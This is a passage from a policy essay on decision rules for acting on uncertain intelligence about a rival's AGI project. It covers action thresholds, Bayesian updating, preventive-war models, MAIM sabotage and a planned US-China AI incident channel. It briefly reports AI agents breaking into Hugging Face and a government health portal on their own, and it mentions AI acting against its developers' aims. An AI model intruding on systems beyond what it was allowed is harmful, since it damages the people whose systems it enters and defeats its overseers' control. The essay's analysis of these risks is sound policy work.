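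Unlike the Bush administration, the participants also put a great deal of effort into deciding how to check the claims. That is encouraging, though it is easier to be open-minded in an exercise than under a president who already favors war. But asking for more evidence can delay a response. Most of the participants' requests were for things a government should build before a crisis, such as a team that can test AI systems, and those would be of little use if officials asked for them only after the warning arrived.

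The exercise also removed many of the reasons leaders ignore warnings. Israeli ministers in October 1973 remembered a costly alert in the spring, and their intelligence chief told them war was very unlikely. RAND's participants had come to discuss an AGI crisis, so they knew the report mattered. They had no earlier false alarm to remember and no other business competing for their attention during those two hours. People who took the warning seriously under these conditions might still ignore a similar report among dozens of others on an ordinary day.

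CNAS has called for an exercise on when the United States should intervene against a Chinese AI project. Its organizers could also use it to test how officials respond to unreliable warnings. They could bring the same officials back for several sessions, mix a few warnings of dangerous projects with many reports of ordinary datacenters, and let some early warnings turn out to be false. They could then count how often the officials chose to sabotage a harmless project and how often they ignored a dangerous one, and see whether a false alarm in one session changed what they did in the next.

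## Decision rules for uncertain warnings

An exercise that counted officials' mistakes would need a standard for judging their decisions. One possible standard is that officials should act if the danger's probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise hold back. That threshold depends on how much harm the danger would do, how likely action is to stop it, and the downsides of acting. The same report may therefore justify a diplomatic question but not sabotage.

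### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *L* the loss if nobody stops it. Let *q* be the chance that acting would stop it, and *W* the expected cost of acting, including the risk of retaliation. Acting prevents an expected loss of *pqL*, so it is worthwhile only if

*pqL* > *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*qL*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the action threshold. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if a rival had superintelligence and 20 by attempting sabotage, and sabotage would work half the time. The threshold is then 20 / (0.5 × 100) = 40 percent. If sabotage would work only one time in five, the threshold is 100 percent, and a leader certain of the danger would only break even by acting. For a reversible step that sets the country back 2 units and also works one time in five, the threshold is 10 percent.

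For an attack on a nuclear power, *W* would depend mostly on the risk of war. Suppose a war would do 150 units of harm, since it could be worse than the danger itself, and the other harms of sabotage total 5. A 10 percent chance of war makes *W* 20, as above. A 20 percent chance makes it 35 and raises the threshold from 40 to 70 percent. A leader who judged the rival's laboratory correctly could still make a serious mistake by misjudging how the rival would retaliate.

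Beliefs about *L* matter as much. Someone who accepts James Fearon's argument that AGI could not reliably destroy a nuclear arsenal might put the loss at 40 units instead of 100, and would then never favor sabotage if the other values stayed the same. This helps explain why participants in RAND's exercises who read the same reports wanted different responses.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines how such beliefs affect the risk of war. It sets out the variables that create pressure for preventive attack and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the paper, concluded that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also described a dilemma for advisers, who might make policymakers readier to attack by explaining how much AI could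 change the world. This fits the formula, in which a larger *L* lowers the threshold. Advisers can explain *W* just as clearly, which is better than keeping leaders ignorant, because ignorant leaders would also neglect modest precautions.

The formula also assumes that acting costs the same whether or not the danger is real. Stalin's choice in 1941 was different, because an alert could provoke Hitler only if he had not already decided to attack. If a justified attack costs *J* and a mistaken one costs *M*, acting is worthwhile when

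*p*(*qL* − *J*) > (1 − *p*)*M*, or *p* > *M* / (*M* + *qL* − *J*).

Suppose sabotaging a dangerous project carries a loss of 10, because other governments would largely forgive it, and sabotaging a harmless one carries a loss of 40, because they would punish it. The threshold is then 40 / (40 + 50 − 10) = 50 percent.

### How far a report should move the estimate

A threshold is useless without an estimate of *p*. Suppose 5 percent of rival projects that attract attention are dangerous. Analysts then see an indicator, such as a sudden halt in publication, that 80 percent of dangerous projects would show and 20 percent of harmless ones would show too. The probability of danger rises to

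(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17 percent.

A second indicator that is equally good and independent of the first raises the probability from 17 to 46 percent, just above the threshold for sabotage. If the second report repeats the first source, the probability stays at 17 percent.

Analysts often do not know whether two reports share a source. They may think a second report is equally likely to be a copy of the first or independent of it. In that case, once the first report exists, a second would appear 90 percent of the time if the project is dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it is harmless. The second report then raises the probability that the project is dangerous to only 24 percent. Secrecy about a source, as in Curveball's case, can make a second report weak evidence.

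The assumption that harmless projects show each indicator 20 percent of the time is probably the hardest to get right. If the rate is 30 percent, two independent indicators bring the probability to 27 percent instead of 46, well below the level needed to justify sabotage. A government could study how often ordinary work in its own laboratories produces the same signs, although foreign laboratories may behave differently.

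The next table applies three rules to 1,000 suspicious projects, 50 of them dangerous. It uses the original figures of 80 and 20 percent.

| Rule | Dangerous projects attacked | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack if the first indicator appears | 40 | 10 | 190 |
| Attack if either of two indicators appears | 48 | 2 | 342 |
| Attack only if both appear | 32 | 18 | 38 |

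Given the values used earlier, only the last rule is worth following. It prevents an expected loss of 1,600 units (32 × 50) and causes a loss of 1,400 (70 × 20), while the other two cause far more loss than they prevent. But following it still means acting against more harmless projects than dangerous ones and missing over a third of the dangerous ones.

### One percent and certainty

Vice President Cheney's "one percent doctrine" sets a very low threshold for acting on a warning. The journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, which made the phrase famous, reports that Cheney set this rule in November 2001, when American officials feared that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance of this, the government had to respond as though it were certain.

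A one percent threshold is correct when acting would prevent a loss a hundred times as large as the loss it causes. If the threatened loss is 100 units and the response has a one in two chance of preventing it, the response can cause a loss of at most half a unit. Some responses to the Pakistani reports caused losses this small relative to the threat. George Tenet, the CIA director, flew to Islamabad and pressed Pakistan's president to investigate the scientists. The invasion of Iraq caused far greater losses, and a one percent chance of Iraqi weapons could not have justified it unless the weapons would have done many times more harm than the war.

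Cheney's rule has a further problem when the response can also cause a catastrophe. If sabotaging a Chinese datacenter had a one percent chance of starting a nuclear war, a leader who applied the rule consistently would have to treat that war as certain too, so the rule would both require and forbid the sabotage.

Waiting for an unmistakable warning is the opposite mistake. Copple recalls a planning session at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to agree on what "unambiguous warning" meant, and ended up disagreeing more strongly than when they started. She explains that American analysts associate unambiguous warning with high confidence, and ambiguous warning with moderate and sometimes low confidence. High confidence is still a judgment, but planners come to treat it as a guarantee that they will know in time.

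A leader who insists on certainty sets the threshold at 100 percent, which makes sense only if acting would cost at least as much as it could save. That is seldom true of putting troops on alert. Certainty also tends to arrive late, when *q* has fallen. Copple uses the strategist Thomas Mahnken's chain of four steps that a warning must complete: an intelligence service notices what the enemy is doing, analysts interpret it correctly, leaders decide to act, and they choose the right action. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

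Even a good warning can fail at the third step. American and British services gave three months' notice of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, she writes, but the invasion still caught Germany and France off guard because they refused to believe Putin was serious.

Copple wants commanders to write plans that start from ambiguous warning and from a rival's readiness for war. This is sound advice for defensive alerts, and Short and Kimmel would have done better with it in 1941. She supports it by counting dozens of surprises for every success like the Ukrainian forecast, but that count leaves out ambiguous warnings that came to nothing. A plan that moves troops whenever a rival looks ready will often move them needlessly. An army can usually tolerate that, but a government could not tolerate the consequences of sabotaging foreign laboratories on the same principle.

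### Smaller steps, and waiting

Leaders rarely have to choose between attacking and doing nothing. In the table below, the loss is again 100 units, and the last column applies if a leader picks only one response.

| Response | Cost | Chance of stopping the danger | Threshold on its own | Best choice when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the rival for an explanation | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 5–15% |
| Take a reversible step, such as suspending chip sales | 2 | 20% | 10% | 15–60% |
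| Sabotage the project | 20 | 50% | 40% | Above 60% |

The probability needed to justify sabotage rises from 40 to 60 percent when a milder, reversible option is available. Sabotage must then be better than that option, and it adds only 30 points to the chance of success for 18 more units of cost (18 / 30 = 60 percent). At 46 percent, after two independent indicators, a leader who compared sabotage only with doing nothing would mistakenly attack.

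Elazar's decision in the autumn of 1973 to send tanks to the Golan while he still thought war unlikely was a graded response of this kind. Stalin erred in June 1941 partly because he saw no difference between digging anti-tank defenses and mobilizing the whole army.

However, mild steps can make stronger ones less effective. A rival that loses its chip supply will guess that it is under suspicion and may harden its datacenters. If the chance of successful sabotage then dropped from 50 to 30 percent, the threshold for sabotage on its own would rise to 67 percent. Escalation ladders like the one in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depend on stronger steps still working after a government has taken milder ones. This may not hold for cyberattacks, which often depend on surprise.

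A leader can also wait for better evidence while action would still work. In the 46 percent case, with sabotage as the only option, attacking now has an expected gain of about 3 units (0.46 × 50, minus 20 for the attack itself). If waiting a month would reveal whether the danger was real, the leader could attack only if it was. Waiting would then be better as long as the chance of success after a month was still at least a little over a quarter, about half of what it had been.

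Evidence is seldom so conclusive. If the month brought only one more indicator as good as the earlier ones, waiting would be better as long as the chance of success stayed above about 34 percent. Even modest evidence can therefore justify a considerable loss of effectiveness when the decision is close. Waiting gains nothing if no new evidence is likely to come, so leaders who delay should be able to say what evidence they expect and by what date.

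They also need to know how quickly *q* is falling. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, thinks a rival would probably have time to notice and respond, though an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could take it by surprise. An American president who waited until the CIA's most probable date for the Soviet bomb would have been almost four years late. Any deadline for deciding should therefore be based on the earliest plausible date rather than the most probable one.

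### Triggers set in advance

Stokes advises leaders to decide in advance what intelligence would justify intervention. This would protect them from changing the standard under pressure, but a rival could plan around it. Copple describes the Israeli "Concept" as an informal checklist of steps to war, and Egypt planned an attack that did not require those steps.

A trigger becomes a weaker indicator once the rival has studied it. Suppose dangerous projects used to show a sign 80 percent of the time but now show it only 40 percent of the time because their managers know to hide it. Harmless projects still show it 20 percent of the time. If analysts initially put the probability that a project is dangerous at 5 percent, seeing the sign now raises it to about 10 percent, compared with 17 percent before. Not seeing the sign lowers it only to 3.8 percent, nearly three times the earlier figure of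 1.3 percent. Officials who keep using the old figures will underestimate the risk when the sign is absent, especially from rivals that are good at hiding it.

A rival can also set off a trigger on purpose. Sadat claimed he did this to Israel in spring 1973 to make it pay for a mobilization. In an AI race, a third country could forge evidence of a dangerous project, hoping that two competitors would damage each other.

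Deterrence requires a rival to know what it must not do, but secret triggers are harder to evade. A government could therefore publish the forbidden activity, such as fully automated AI research, and keep secret the signs it would use to detect that activity. It could also prefer signs that are hard to hide, such as very large power use. The safest trigger probably commits leaders to meet within a day to review the evidence and its weaknesses, and leaves the choice of response open. If the response were automatic, anyone who could produce the sign could set off an attack.

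### Dissent and Betts's doubt

Organized dissent is the usual remedy after an intelligence failure, but Israel's devil's advocate unit did not prevent the surprise of October 7, 2023. Betts had predicted something like this in his 1978 essay "Analysis, War, and Decision", which argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought that most of the fatal errors came from leaders' preconceptions and wishful thinking, which no reorganization removes, and that each reform tended to bring a new fault. Analysts who always present the worst case will provoke expensive alerts, and leaders will learn to ignore them. Leaders who hear several competing views can choose the one they like, and an official devil's advocate may become a ritual.

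The table of 1,000 projects gives some support to Betts's pessimism, since each change of rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. After a surprise attack, a commission will usually recommend something like acting on either indicator, and after a false alarm it will recommend waiting for both. Neither recommendation improves the evidence. Betts expected only small gains from reform and thought that governments should plan on being surprised sometimes.

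His doubt is less persuasive against reforms that improve the indicators, because better indicators reduce both errors at once. If harmless projects showed each sign 10 percent of the time instead of 20, the rule that requires both signs would still catch 32 dangerous projects but would hit about 10 harmless ones instead of 38. Dissenters can help with this if their job is specific enough. A devil's advocate who says only that the prevailing view may be wrong adds very little, but one who finds that harmless laboratories stop publishing 30 percent of the time, not 20, lowers the estimate from 46 percent to 36, which is below the threshold for sabotage and so changes the decision.

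### When the rival knows the rule

A government's rule for acting also influences *p*, which the discussion so far has treated as a fact to estimate. A rival decides whether to start a dangerous project partly by guessing how others will respond. Formal models, which work out what each side would do if it expected the other to reason well, are useful mainly for studying this influence.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), analyze a state that could secretly arm and an adversary that could attack it first. If the adversary could see every weapons program, the threat of preventive war would deter the programs and there would be peace. If a program can escape detection, the first state may be tempted to finish it and present it as a fait accompli. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro offer the American invasion of Iraq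 as an example.

A simplified version, in which the adversary has no evidence about whether the first state is building weapons, shows why. If the first state always built them, the adversary would always attack, and building would be pointless. If it never did, the adversary would never attack, so the first state could build safely. Neither pattern can last, so each side has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the first state builds just often enough that its adversary does equally well by attacking or waiting. That frequency is the action threshold, *W* / (*qL*).

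At a threshold of 40 percent, 60 percent of attacks in this simple game would hit a state that was building nothing. If the attacker lost less by attacking and *W* fell from 20 to 5, the threshold would be 10 percent. The first state would build much less often, but 90 percent of the attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also conclude, from a fuller model, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

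Hendrycks and colleagues count the relative ease of sabotage as one of MAIM's strengths. In the model, easy sabotage does deter dangerous projects, as they hope, but it also means that most of the projects a government sabotaged on weak evidence would be harmless. The model's peaceful outcome depends on each side being able to see what the other is building, so inspections matter more than the threat of sabotage.

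Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe add time to the problem in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). One state works on a bomb over many periods, while another receives imperfect intelligence about its effort and progress. The second state has little reason to attack a program it believes is far from success, because it can wait and learn more. Attacking becomes attractive when the intelligence suggests the bomb is close. Overestimating progress can therefore lead to a needless war, and underestimating it to an unexpected bomb. The model fits AI less well, because AI development lacks the recognizable end that a bomb program has.

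Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China. He begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. In his version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the outcome is mutual sabotage. In an example with invented numbers, each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is better than cooperation against a cooperator (4 to 3) and against a saboteur (1 to 0), so both countries choose it and get 1 point each.

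Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, each of which makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition helps cooperation in many games by letting players punish a betrayal later. But if one side wins the race outright, the loser could have no later round in which to punish anyone.

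Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, or AI that acts against its developers' aims. In the invented game, suppose that any sabotage sets off such dangers and takes 2 points from each player. A player facing a cooperator now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by sabotaging, so mutual cooperation can last. But a player facing a saboteur still does better by sabotaging, which gives −1, than by cooperating, which gives −2. Each side would therefore cooperate only if it expected the other to, and a false report that the other had begun sabotage would be enough to end cooperation.

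An earlier RAND study, from late 2025, applies the same dilemma to a different choice. Each country either pushes for AGI as fast as possible, for fear of giving the other a decisive edge, or decides that the risks of speed outweigh the advantage of being first. Both studies treat the countries as two players who know the payoffs. In practice neither government knows them, and the companies doing the research have payoffs of their own.

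### Asking the rival

A government can check a suspicious report by asking the other government about it. On September 25, 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House said that the United States and China would create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

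The channel was still a plan weeks later. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides "had agreed to establish" it. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That account does not mention the channel, and VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included even the agreement on military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI. Neither government appears to have said by late November that the channel was open.

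The planned US-China AI incident channel may be useful for a narrower purpose than checking on a rival's laboratory. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country on its own. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later said that one had breached a government health portal. If such an agent got into a Chinese ministry's systems, Beijing would have to judge whether Washington had sent it. A prompt explanation, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might keep Beijing from wrongly concluding that it had.

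Triolo thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and employ technical staff to run the channel. Other specialists would reserve the channel for worse events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and his colleague Melanie Sisson says both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

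None of these proposals covers the most important question for MAIM, which is whether a laboratory has begun fully automated research. A government could still ask, and the answer would be evidence even if the rival might lie. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a state with a harmless project would give an explanation outsiders could verify, and a 30 percent chance that a state with a dangerous project would. A verifiable explanation would then lower the probability of danger from 46 percent to 27 percent, and a refusal would raise it to 66 percent. According to the earlier table, 66 percent is high enough to justify sabotage.

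The 70 percent figure is optimistic, though. A company with a valuable secret has good reason to refuse even if its project is harmless, and if companies with harmless projects refused as often as those with dangerous ones, asking would reveal nothing. Asking can also endanger a source by disclosing what the questioner has noticed. A vague question protects the source but is easier to evade.

The channel may not last, either. The two governments first held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the arrangement did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Triolo expects the new channel to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of a piece in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Officials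 who have exchanged routine reports for years will know how often the other side's explanations turned out to be true. Without that experience, they would have to guess during a crisis.

### Measures that help either way

Some precautions are worth taking even if the warning is false. Suppose a measure brings ordinary benefits worth *b*, whatever the rival is doing. It is worth taking if *b* + *pqL* > *W*. If *b* alone is larger than *W*, the threshold is zero, and nobody has to settle what the rival is doing before acting.

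This is the appeal of RAND's "Rideout" strategy. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They want measures that avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for similar policies. He describes competition in AI as a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, he argues that resilience could be a source of strategic advantage, which would make *b* large.

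Resilience also raises the threshold for sabotage. If better defenses cut the loss from a rival's breakthrough from 100 units to 50, the threshold doubles from 40 to 80 percent, and two independent indicators no longer come close to justifying sabotage. A less vulnerable leader can more safely wait for better evidence and loses less by trusting a reassuring report that turns out to be wrong. Israel had little of this protection in 1973, so every estimate of Egypt's intentions mattered a great deal.

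The weak point is the assumption that defenses would halve the loss. Anyone who agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that a lead in AI would be overwhelming will expect the loss to stay near 100 whatever defenses a country builds, and will keep the lower threshold. The two parts of Rideout would also look different from Beijing. Backup generators threaten nobody, but a program to counter Chinese AI weapons could involve capabilities that work equally well for an attack, so Chinese analysts would have to estimate the probability of an attack too.
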